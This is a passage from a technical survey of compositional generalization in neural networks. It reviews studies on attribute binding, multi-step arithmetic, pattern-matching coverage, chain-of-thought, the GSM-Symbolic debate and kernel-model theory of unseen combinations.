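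Ma and colleagues also replaced the pictures in four benchmarks, including Winoground and ARO, with random noise. CLIP's accuracy fell to about chance, as it should. LLaVA's accuracy hardly changed, so it must have chosen most of its answers from the text alone, as Hsieh and colleagues' text-only models did when they beat CLIP. LLaVA's scores on these benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of attribute binding.

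Connecting CLIP to a language model does not always let the combined system use the information in CLIP's image vectors about which colour belongs to which object. In a 2024 experiment that Koishigarina and colleagues cite, LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at finding the one object with an unusual combination of colour and shape, although a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors can do this well. LLaVA-1.5 is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so its errors do not show how often current models attach a colour to the wrong object.

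## Multi-step problems and the pattern-matching explanation

A calculation with several steps is also a compound. Its atoms are single steps, such as multiplying two digits or looking up one fact. A new problem may need familiar steps in a sequence that never occurred in training. A network that has stored enough sequences, or pieces of them, can answer many such problems without working through the steps. Researchers often call this pattern matching, but for years few defined the term.

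### Long multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on three tasks that a person can solve by following a fixed procedure. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was solving logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible total without picking two that are next to each other. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, for example, the best choice is 3 and 5.

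They described each solution as a computation graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows run into it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. One node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Another holds 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. Larger numbers need graphs with more nodes and longer paths.

Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to near zero on larger ones. To test whether lack of practice explained this, the experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step before answering, and when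 they trained it on the question-answer pairs for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

This is clear evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. It is weaker evidence about recombination, because the larger problems also have longer answers, and length alone causes errors, as it did on COGS. In a further test, a smaller network was trained from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four, with each digit as a separate token. It failed even on three-digit by three-digit problems, a size within its training range.

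Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate. If each of $n$ steps independently goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the probability of getting them all right is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, this is 37% for 100 steps. For a procedure that applies one step repeatedly, they allowed a wrong result to become right again with probability at most $c$, which limits accuracy on very long problems to

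$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, the limit is 9%. They argue that $c$ is small because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. But a solver that checks its work can recover without luck, and if checking raised $c$ to 0.09, the limit would be 90%. The argument also applies to a person working with pencil and paper, so it does not identify a weakness specific to transformers.

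### Digits that can be guessed

Networks often got part of a product right even when the whole answer was wrong. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, which measures how much some of the input reveals about one part of the output:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, the average uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The result is 0 if $X$ gives no information about $Y$ and 1 if $X$ determines $Y$.

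Take 347 × 268 = 92,996. Writing the factors as 340 + 7 and 260 + 8 gives

$$347\times 268 = 340\times 260 + 340\times 8 + 7\times 260 + 7\times 8.$$

The first three products are multiples of ten, so the answer ends in 6, the last digit of 7 × 8 = 56. The product of any two numbers ending in 7 and 8 also ends in 6. The tens digit takes more work because it depends on the 5 carried from 56, on 4 × 8 and on 7 × 6.

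The last digit of only one factor gives much less information about the last digit of the product. If the last digits of both factors are random, the last digit of the product has an entropy of 3.03 bits. Knowing one factor's last digit reduces this to 2.36 bits on average, a relative information gain of 0.22. The table gives the values for three-digit numbers, with products padded with a leading zero to six digits where necessary.

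| Known digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | Last | 0.22 |
| Last digits of both | Last | 1.00 |
| First digits of both | First | 0.79 |
| Last digits of both | Second to last | 0.10 |

As predicted, the models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer. A correct last digit is therefore poor evidence that a model has carried out the multiplication.

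### Fragments seen in training

To explain the fully correct answers, Dziri and colleagues looked for pieces of each test calculation in the training data. For every node, they counted how often the subgraph of all the values leading to it occurred in training. These subgraphs were much more common in training when the model's final answer was right. The researchers concluded that transformers may reduce multi-step reasoning to matching subgraphs.

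The correlation does not prove this. Subgraphs that involve few digits tend to recur more often and are also easier to compute by any method. A network gradually learning the real procedure would probably become reliable first on the steps it had practised most. Part of the correlation may also follow from the formal definition, which takes the subgraphs from the work that the model itself wrote. If the model wrote 7 × 8 = 54, that step could not match anything in the training set, where all the work was correct.

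The model's written steps are better evidence that it sometimes reached answers in other ways. After training with written steps, GPT-3 correctly answered some four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size not included in that training. In 82.3% of these cases, the steps contained at least one error, so the correct answer did not follow from them as written. Dziri and colleagues could not examine the model's internal activity, so they could not tell what had produced these correct answers.

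### A definition of pattern matching

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined pattern matching precisely enough to predict which new inputs it can handle. Their main example is a two-hop task, which takes three tokens and applies one function after another:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3).$$

The learner sees only the three inputs and the final answer. Suppose Ann's mother, Bob's aunt and Dan's boss are the same woman, Carol, but her name never appears in the training data.

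| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother's birthplace | Paris | Training |
| Bob's aunt's birthplace | Paris | Training |
| Ann's mother's job | Pilot | Training |
| Dan's boss's hobby | Chess | Training |
| Bob's aunt's job | Pilot | New, inside coverage |
| Bob's aunt's hobby | Chess | New, outside coverage |

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" share only one context, "birthplace", and the answer there is the same for both. A learner can therefore substitute one phrase for the other and work out that Bob's aunt is a pilot. It can't work out the aunt's hobby, because the only question about a hobby concerns Dan's boss, and no shared context links "Dan's boss" to either of the other phrases.

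The general definition has three parts:

- Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if the training data show them in at least $k$ shared contexts and they give the same answer in every one.
- The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if replacing a fragment with an equivalent one turns one input into the other.
- The $k$-coverage of the training data consists of every input that a path in this graph connects to a training input.

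Pattern matching is generalization by such substitutions, so it cannot generalize beyond coverage. In the table, Bob's aunt's job is inside coverage for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. Coverage depends only on the data and $k$, so an experimenter can compute it before training a network. The blue circle from the colour-and-shape example is outside coverage because red and blue never gave the same output. Generalizing to it requires some other assumption, such as that the contributions of colour and shape add up.

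### How much evidence a network needs

Chang and colleagues filled in both functions at random, using 50 tokens. This removed regularities that might have given the network another way to find the answer. They set aside 30% of the entries of each function, which left about 61,000 possible training inputs, and trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on 10,000 of them.

On inputs outside coverage, the network's accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long it trained. This result was mainly a check on the design, because these inputs used random entries that the training data had never revealed, so no learner could have done better. With 5,000 training examples, every test input built from known entries was already inside 1-coverage. Yet even with 10,000, the network learned inputs with little supporting evidence slowly or not at all. Accuracy rose with the largest $k$ for which an input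 was covered.

A single shared context is not enough to show that two fragments are equivalent. Ann's mother and Bob's aunt might be two different women who were both born in Paris. With 50 tokens and random functions, about 50 of every 2,500 pairs of fragments have the same intermediate value. Of the other 2,450, about 49 will agree in any given context by chance. The odds that two fragments are equivalent are therefore about even after one agreement and about 50 to 1 in favor after two.

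Fragments with the same intermediate value had similar internal vectors in some of the network's layers, and these clusters were tighter for inputs with more evidence (a higher $k$). Changing these vectors changed the answers, so the network was using them. In effect, it had learned its own symbol for Carol, though not necessarily one that resembled the vector of any word in its vocabulary.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data pattern matching needs on the two-hop task. With $n$ tokens and a random training set of size $N$, a learner that generalizes throughout $k$-coverage will very probably handle every new combination of known entries if $N$ is at least of order

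$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. For $k$ of 2 or more, they also proved that substantially less data is not enough for some two-hop tasks. The exponent is 2 for $k=1$, 2.25 for $k=2$, and approaches 2.5 as $k$ grows.

In experiments, the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required nearly five times as much data. The number of possible inputs grows eightfold, so the required share of them shrinks. For a three-hop task, the exponent was 2.58. The exponent barely changed between GPT-2 networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also had a two-hop exponent within the predicted range.

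Substitution runs into a different problem when one input affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the question is how Carol signs a birthday card. She writes "Mum" to Ann and "Auntie" to Bob. "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" both still refer to Carol, but they are no longer interchangeable because the answer also depends on the relation. Only fragments with the same relation are interchangeable, such as "Ann's mother" and "Ann's brother's mother" if we treat each person as one token.

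Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, the second function receives $x_2$ both directly and through the first function. GPT-2 could not fully learn this task in the normal training time, even from 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, and a much larger GPT-2 did not do significantly better. GPT-2 reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its vectors still formed separate clusters for each value of $x_2$, so it had learned many context-dependent versions of the intermediate value instead of one.

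Random functions let researchers isolate pattern matching, but few real tasks are so irregular. Someone who knows that multiplication is commutative can get 8 × 7 from 7 × 8 without a shared context, and someone who knows that "mother" means the same thing in both halves of "Ann's mother's mother" can reuse one fact at two points in a chain. Chang and colleagues classify these as mechanisms separate from pattern matching. Their results therefore show what pattern matching can achieve on its own, not that large language models have no other mechanisms.

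### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Examining a network's components can help distinguish these mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four language models use to answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran each model on one prompt, replaced a single component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and considered the component important if the probabilities of the two answers changed substantially.

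Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, did most of its arithmetic with a small share of its neurons, the individual units of the network. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough, and each of the four operations used a partly different set. Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when an operand was even.

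No single neuron of this kind determines the answer. Suppose one boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts even numbers, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. Together they put 158, 168 and 178 ahead of all other numbers, and another neuron with a narrower range can then put 158 first. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because the model adds up the contributions of many independent rules instead of carrying out one procedure.

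They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics and then tested whether the model relied on them. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts it applied to, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from unrelated heuristics. These tests provide causal evidence that the model relied on the heuristics, which the subgraph counts in *Faith and Fate* could not provide.

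A heuristic in this sense can work on new data. A rule about last digits, for example, is exact for numbers of any size. The result therefore does not fit a simple contrast between memorizing and calculating. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from missing rules. But the heuristics that applied to the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

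Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic themselves, and they studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. Long multiplication requires separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently. They also tested only answers given immediately, without written steps.

### Two facts in a row

A network can also learn to carry out separate steps internally. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on about 40,000 invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on many conclusions such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested it on conclusions it had not seen.

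The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got fewer than 10% of the new conclusions right. After about 50 times as much training, it was almost perfect. Researchers call such a late rise in accuracy grokking. Grokking did not occur in the multiplication experiments with GPT-3.

The internal changes suggest why the network generalized in this case. At first, it mostly stored each conclusion separately. Later, it formed a two-step circuit in which the lower layers looked up Barack's wife and the upper layers looked up her year of birth. In one experiment, the training set had 7.2 conclusions for every basic fact. Memorizing everything then takes 8.2 stored items per fact, while the circuit needs at most two, one copy of the fact in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours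 the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the network generalized sooner when there were more conclusions per fact, but not when the whole dataset was larger.

However, the circuit did not work for all facts. Wang and colleagues had included 5% of the basic facts without any conclusions drawn from them. The network could recall each of these facts but never learned to combine them, even after 2 million training steps. Questions that combined them could be answered from the training data, unlike the questions outside coverage in Chang's experiment. The network failed because training did not push it to store those facts a second time in its upper layers, where the second lookup takes place.

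Results on a different task confirmed that where the network stored facts mattered. When the network had to compare two people's ages, it also succeeded on facts it had seen only individually. It could look up both ages in parallel in the same layers, so one copy of each was enough. On the two-hop task, sharing weights between layers improved generalization to the isolated facts, which fits the advantage of universal transformers on some of the earlier benchmarks.

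Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, found a similar advantage when networks learned several tasks in succession. They compared BERT with ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Each task was a chain of instructions in scrambled order, like "b is a flipped" and "c is b unchanged", and the network had to work out the state of every variable.

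BERT and ALBERT both learned chains of four variables perfectly in the first task. On longer chains, BERT was at chance from the fifth variable on, while ALBERT still did well. BERT had apparently learned a shortcut for the trained length, and ALBERT something closer to a loop that repeats one operation. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster, but after each new task, both networks almost completely forgot the previous ones.

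Neither ALBERT nor BERT could combine what it had learned in separate tasks. Training on data that gradually mixed the tasks fixed this for ALBERT, but BERT kept using the shortcut it had learned earlier. The networks were small and the problem was artificial, but the result shows that an early shortcut can limit what later training achieves, even when the later data require a more general solution.

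### Does writing out the steps help?

Chain-of-thought reasoning means having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer. The model can then read an intermediate result from its own text instead of holding it internally. When Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the intermediate values, the exponent for the amount of data required on three-hop tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five hops then needed nearly the same amount of data, as if each were a series of single lookups. Writing the steps helped less with path ambiguity. It improved accuracy, but the network still failed to generalize perfectly and formed partly context-dependent vectors.

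Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) take a more sceptical view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the result of each.

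One experiment used the same design as the missing blue circle. The training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations, and the test used the fourth, moving a letter to the end twice. The models had seen this operation as both a first and a second step, but never twice in a row. Their intermediate steps were always correct, but only 0.01% of their final answers were. Zhao and colleagues report that the models applied the most similar pair from training instead.

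In another experiment, the models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other. They wrote the wrong intermediate step every time but always gave the right answer, because both orders give the same result. Like GPT-3's correct multiplication answers despite faulty steps, these cases show that a model's written steps can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

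Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the expected test error:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error on one example, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no examples in common. But this is only an upper limit. It allows the error to grow with $\Delta$ without implying that it must. Once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least $B$, which no error can exceed anyway. For a test made up entirely of new compounds, $\Delta$ is 1, so the bound says nothing about how well a model will do.

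The experiments are good evidence that writing out steps does not guarantee compositional generalization, but weaker evidence that the steps are an illusion. Adding a tiny share (about 0.015%) of examples of the missing kind quickly fixed the failure, so the model had probably already learned much of what the task requires. A model that sees two operations and three pairs of them also has very little reason to expect that any operation can follow any other.

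Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the letter tasks. They acknowledge that these tasks lack much of the variety of natural language, and that only the companies know what commercial models were trained on, which makes it hard to measure how far a real question is from the training data. Their results therefore do not show how often large reasoning models fail on new problems in ordinary use.

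### Word problems with new numbers

The dispute over pattern matching reached a wide audience through grade-school mathematics. GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that has learned them should do about equally well on every version.

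Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Accuracy varied between sets of question versions, by about 15 points for one small model, and most models did better on the original questions than on the new ones. For the strongest, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing numbers affected accuracy more than changing names did. One explanation is that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from training and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

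Another of their tests added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy for every model, in one case by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause usually did not help.

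Statisticians soon objected to the work. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) extended an earlier critique of it and argued for more careful analysis of language-model tests. In the fullest reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on the questions with changed names and numbers. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so they are not independent. After allowing for differences in difficulty between templates, the reanalysis found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight models.

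Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After controlling for this, they found that the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

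The reanalysis undermines the general claim that changing the numbers reveals an inability to reason. But a nonsignificant result does not prove that accuracy stayed the same, especially with just 100 original questions to compare against. The size of the numbers also does not entirely rule out pattern matching. It moves the problem from choosing the steps to doing the arithmetic, where a bag of heuristics might well be less reliable for large numbers.

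The irrelevant clauses had too large an effect to be a statistical accident. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues instead that many of these clauses are ambiguous. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself then answered. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

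One clause that passed was about a shop's discount on purchases of 50 or more, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. One that failed was about three of a player's baskets that were later found to be worth two points instead of three. That could well change the total, so it is reasonable to treat the clause as relevant.

Still, using an AI model as the judge may have made the test too easy. A clause that misleads language models might also mislead the judge, which would then remove it as ambiguous. This is less likely, but still possible, given that a second AI judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The error on the kiwi question was also not a reasonable reading, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Comparing the models with people on the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

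GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was part of the original experiment, where its accuracy fell from 95% to 63%. It also had no clear drop on the filtered questions, so much of the difference between the two results comes from the choice of questions rather than from progress in the models.

By 2026, leading models could reliably solve grade-school word problems, including versions with new numbers and clearly irrelevant clauses. None of these replies retested models on long multiplication, logic grids or the number-picking task from *Faith and Fate*. The scores on those tasks are from the first half of 2023, before the first models trained to reason at length, so they don't measure what current models can do.

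## Mathematical results on unseen combinations

Experiments can show that a network fails on new combinations, but they often can't show whether it could have succeeded. Mathematical analysis can answer this for simplified models. Some theorems identify new combinations that a model will get wrong however long it trains, and others give conditions under which it is certain to succeed.

### Prediction from similarity

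A kernel model predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs, $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The measure of similarity never changes.

A neural network behaves much like a kernel model if training barely changes its internal features, the intermediate quantities it computes from an input. Theorists call this the kernel regime. It occurs in very wide networks, in networks that start with large weights, and, under some conditions, in the fine-tuning of language models. In many other networks, training changes the features substantially, which is called feature learning.

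Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how kernel models handle new combinations. They assumed the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. This rules out easier routes to the right answer, such as treating blue circles as green ones because the two colors are similar.

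Real features never meet this assumption exactly. But Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that an infinitely wide network with random weights preserves the property if its inputs have it, and that random deviations from it cancel out on average.

### New combinations get a sum

Let the similarity be $k_0$, $k_1$ or $k_2$ for inputs that share no parts, one part or two. If the combination $(b,d)$ is new, no training example shares both parts with it, so the prediction is

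$$f(b,d) = k_0\sum_{\text{all } i}\alpha_i + (k_1-k_0)\sum_{i \text{ with } b}\alpha_i + (k_1-k_0)\sum_{i \text{ with } d}\alpha_i.$$

The first term is the same for every input, the second depends only on $b$, and the third depends only on $d$. The prediction is therefore a sum of one value for each part:

$$f(b,d) = f_1(b) + f_2(d).$$

A training example gets a third value, $f_{12}$, for the combination itself. This value lets the model fit any training data, but new combinations don't have one.

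The general theorem covers inputs with any number of parts. On a new input, the model can only add up values for the single parts and the partial combinations that occurred in training. If an input has three parts and the first two appeared together in training, the sum can include a value for that pair.

In the coloured-shapes example, the training data did not determine the coefficient $d$, which affected only blue circles. A kernel model of this kind has no such term for the blue circle, so it has a built-in bias towards treating colour and shape as separate contributions. Whether this is right depends on the task.

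### Same or different

Some simple tasks cannot be solved by adding. Suppose there are two teams, and a model has to judge whether two players are on the same one. In training, the pairs $(a, e)$, $(e, c)$, $(b, f)$ and $(f, d)$ are labeled as teammates, and $(e, f)$ as opponents. It follows that $a$ and $c$ are teammates, as are $b$ and $d$, while $a$ and $d$ are opponents, as are $b$ and $c$.

If all four of these pairs are new, the model scores each of them with a sum, and so

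$$f(a,c) + f(b,d) = f_1(a)+f_2(c)+f_1(b)+f_2(d) = f(a,d) + f(b,c).$$

The two pairs of teammates have the same total score as the two pairs of opponents. Therefore, no cutoff can have both pairs of teammates above it and both pairs of opponents below it, and more training on the same pairs would not change this.

Ranking looks similar but is easy for a kernel model. If the model gives each player a strength $r$ and scores a match as $r(a) - r(b)$, it can learn from neighbouring pairs and rank everyone. Lippl and Stachenfeld classify other tasks in the same way:

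| Question about two parts | Can a sum answer it for new pairs? |
|---|---|
| What do these numbers add up to? | Yes |
| What is their product? | No |
| Which item ranks higher? | Yes |
| Are both statements true? | Yes, with a cutoff |
| Is exactly one statement true? | No |
| Do the items belong to the same group? | No |

They also tested 1,800 image encoders designed to represent attributes such as shape and position separately. None supported systematic generalization on the same-group task when only a simple readout was trained on top. Representing the parts separately is therefore not enough, because the rest of the system also has to combine them correctly.

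### The memorization leak

A kernel model can also give wrong answers on tasks that a sum can solve. Let $a$ and $c$ stand for 1, and $b$ and $d$ for −1. The model has to add the two numbers. It trains on $(a,c)=2$, $(a,d)=0$ and $(b,c)=0$, and is tested on $(b,d)$, where the right answer is −2.

Let the similarity be 0 for no shared parts, 1 for one, and $2+\gamma$ for two. The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly the features represent a combination as a unit, beyond its separate parts. To fit the training data, the weights must satisfy

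$$(2+\gamma)\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 2,\qquad \alpha_1 + (2+\gamma)\alpha_2 = 0,\qquad \alpha_1 + (2+\gamma)\alpha_3 = 0.$$

The test input shares one part with $(a,d)$, one with $(b,c)$ and none with $(a,c)$. Its prediction is therefore

$$\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = \frac{-4}{(2+\gamma)^2 - 2}.$$

This is the correct −2 when $\gamma = 0$, but only about −0.57 when $\gamma = 1$. Splitting the predictions into values for parts and values for combinations shows where the rest went:

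| | $a$ and $c$, each | $b$ and $d$, each | Combination $(a,c)$ | Combinations $(a,d)$ and $(b,c)$, each | Prediction for $(b,d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 4/7 | −2/7 | 6/7 | −2/7 | −4/7 |

With $\gamma=1$, the model still fits every training example exactly. For $(a,c)$, it adds 4/7 for $a$, 4/7 for $c$ and 6/7 for the combination to get 2. But it has stored part of each training answer under the specific combination, and it has no such value for the unseen combination $(b,d)$. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

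The leak occurs because more than one solution fits the data. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights if it starts from zero. With $\gamma=1$, the purely additive solution needs four weights of size 1, for a sum of 4. Spreading the answer over parts and combinations lowers the sum to 12/7, or about 1.7.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also derived a formula for larger addition tasks. Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4, and training includes every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of $p$ numbers. If the chosen numbers average zero, the model's answer for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

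$$\frac{p}{p+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and zero as the only chosen number, the model answers 3.5 for 3 + 4. With four chosen numbers, it answers 5.6. It makes no difference whether the test numbers are larger than the chosen ones or lie between them.

This shrinkage is serious if the output is a quantity, but it may be harmless if only the sign matters, as in a choice between two categories. As random networks of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative) get deeper, $\gamma$ grows without limit, so a very deep one is effectively a lookup table that does nothing useful with new combinations.

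The stored values are also useful because many rules have exceptions. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied rankings with one exception. For example, a model learns that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to G, but also that E beats C. A model that only adds cannot learn the loop where C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. A model that only stores combinations can learn the loop, but it can't infer that B beats F.

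A model that does some of both scores a new pair by the difference in rank, $r_j - r_k$. For a training pair with the correct answer $y$, its score is

$$m\,y + (1-m)(r_j - r_k),$$

where $m$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the combined features. Such a model can learn the exception and still rank the other items correctly, but only with a suitable balance between the two kinds of features. Without the exception, the balance matters much less. Language models that Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned on rankings generally followed the rule but also made the kinds of systematic mistakes that the theory predicts.

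### The shortcut bias

When some combinations are missing from training, a part that is irrelevant to the task can still help predict the answer on the training data. For example, a kernel model that must output −1 for red objects and +1 for blue ones might train on red squares, red circles and blue squares. With $\gamma=0$, it ignores shape and correctly outputs +1 for the blue circle. With $\gamma=1$, blue contributes 10/21 and circle contributes −4/21, so the output for the blue circle is only 6/21, or about 0.29. Because all the circles in training were red, the model treats the circle shape as weak evidence for red.

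In this small example the answer stays on the right side of zero for any $\gamma$. With three parts, a shortcut can reverse it. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context-dependence task, each input has a cue and two symbols. Cue 1 means that the first symbol determines the answer, and cue 2 means that the second one does. Each symbol has six possible values, of which three mean "yes" and three mean "no". The hardest version leaves out every input whose first symbol means "no" and whose second means "yes":

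| First symbol | Second symbol | Answer with cue 1 | Answer with cue 2 | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A model that outputs "yes" for cue 1 and "no" for cue 2 is right on two-thirds of the training inputs, and it can memorize the rest. This shortcut is wrong on every held-out input.

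The additivity theorem does not rule out success here. Every cue has appeared with every value of each symbol, so a model could add a value for the cue and first symbol to a value for the cue and second symbol, setting the irrelevant value to zero. Yet each kernel model that Lippl and Stachenfeld examined got either all or none of the held-out inputs right. On the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its features represented pairs of parts strongly enough relative to single parts. That relative strength depended on details such as the network's depth and type of unit.

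Leaving out fewer combinations weakened the shortcut. When the test set used only two of the three values on each side, the cue alone predicted 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded. The theory offers one reason why similar experiments on compositional generalization have reached opposite conclusions, since a small change in architecture or training data can move a model from 0% to 100% accuracy.

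Kernel models cannot pass a slightly different test. Suppose two cues both mean "go by the first symbol", but a particular symbol has appeared with only one of them. A kernel model has no value for that symbol with the other cue, but a learner that has learned the cues are interchangeable could apply what it learned with the first. Such inputs can lie inside coverage as Chang and colleagues define it, so a network that learns to substitute one cue for the other can do more than a kernel model.

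### How closely deep networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the predictions on convolutional networks, using pairs or triples of handwritten digits, and on residual networks and vision transformers, using small photographs. A residual network is a deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers, and a vision transformer applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Each category of image stood for one part, such as a number to be added. The researchers trained all the weights, so the networks did not have to behave like kernel models.

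On the addition and context tasks, a sum of values for parts and familiar partial combinations predicted the networks' average answers to new combinations very well. For convolutional networks on the context task, this sum generally explained more than 95% of the variation, but less when the digits were close together or overlapped.

The networks also showed the memorization leak. Their answers to new additions were too close to zero, by an amount roughly proportional to the correct sum. As predicted, convolutional networks shrank the answers more when the two digits overlapped, because a filter that covers both digits at once tends to represent them as a unit. More varied training pairs reduced the shrinkage. Residual networks and vision transformers gave similar but noisier results, and the distance between the pictures made little difference to the transformers.

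On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance when few combinations were missing and worse than chance on the hardest version. Accuracy below 50% is good evidence of a shortcut, because a network that had merely failed to learn the rule would score near 50%.

The results did not match the theory exactly. The convolutional networks' features changed substantially during training, so they were outside the kernel regime, and the amount of shrinkage did not match the formula. In another test, ordinary ReLU networks trained on pairs containing −4 or 4. They then added all the numbers in between perfectly, although the theory predicts the same shrinkage there as for numbers outside the range.

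Feature learning can overcome the limit on same-or-different judgements. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a network with one hidden layer on the team-like task. With large initial weights, the network was in the kernel regime and failed on new pairs, but with very small ones it learned new features and succeeded. It gave equivalent items identical weights, so a unit that responded to familiar pairs from one group also responded to new pairs from that group. Convolutional networks also succeeded when the digits were far enough apart, but failed when they overlapped.

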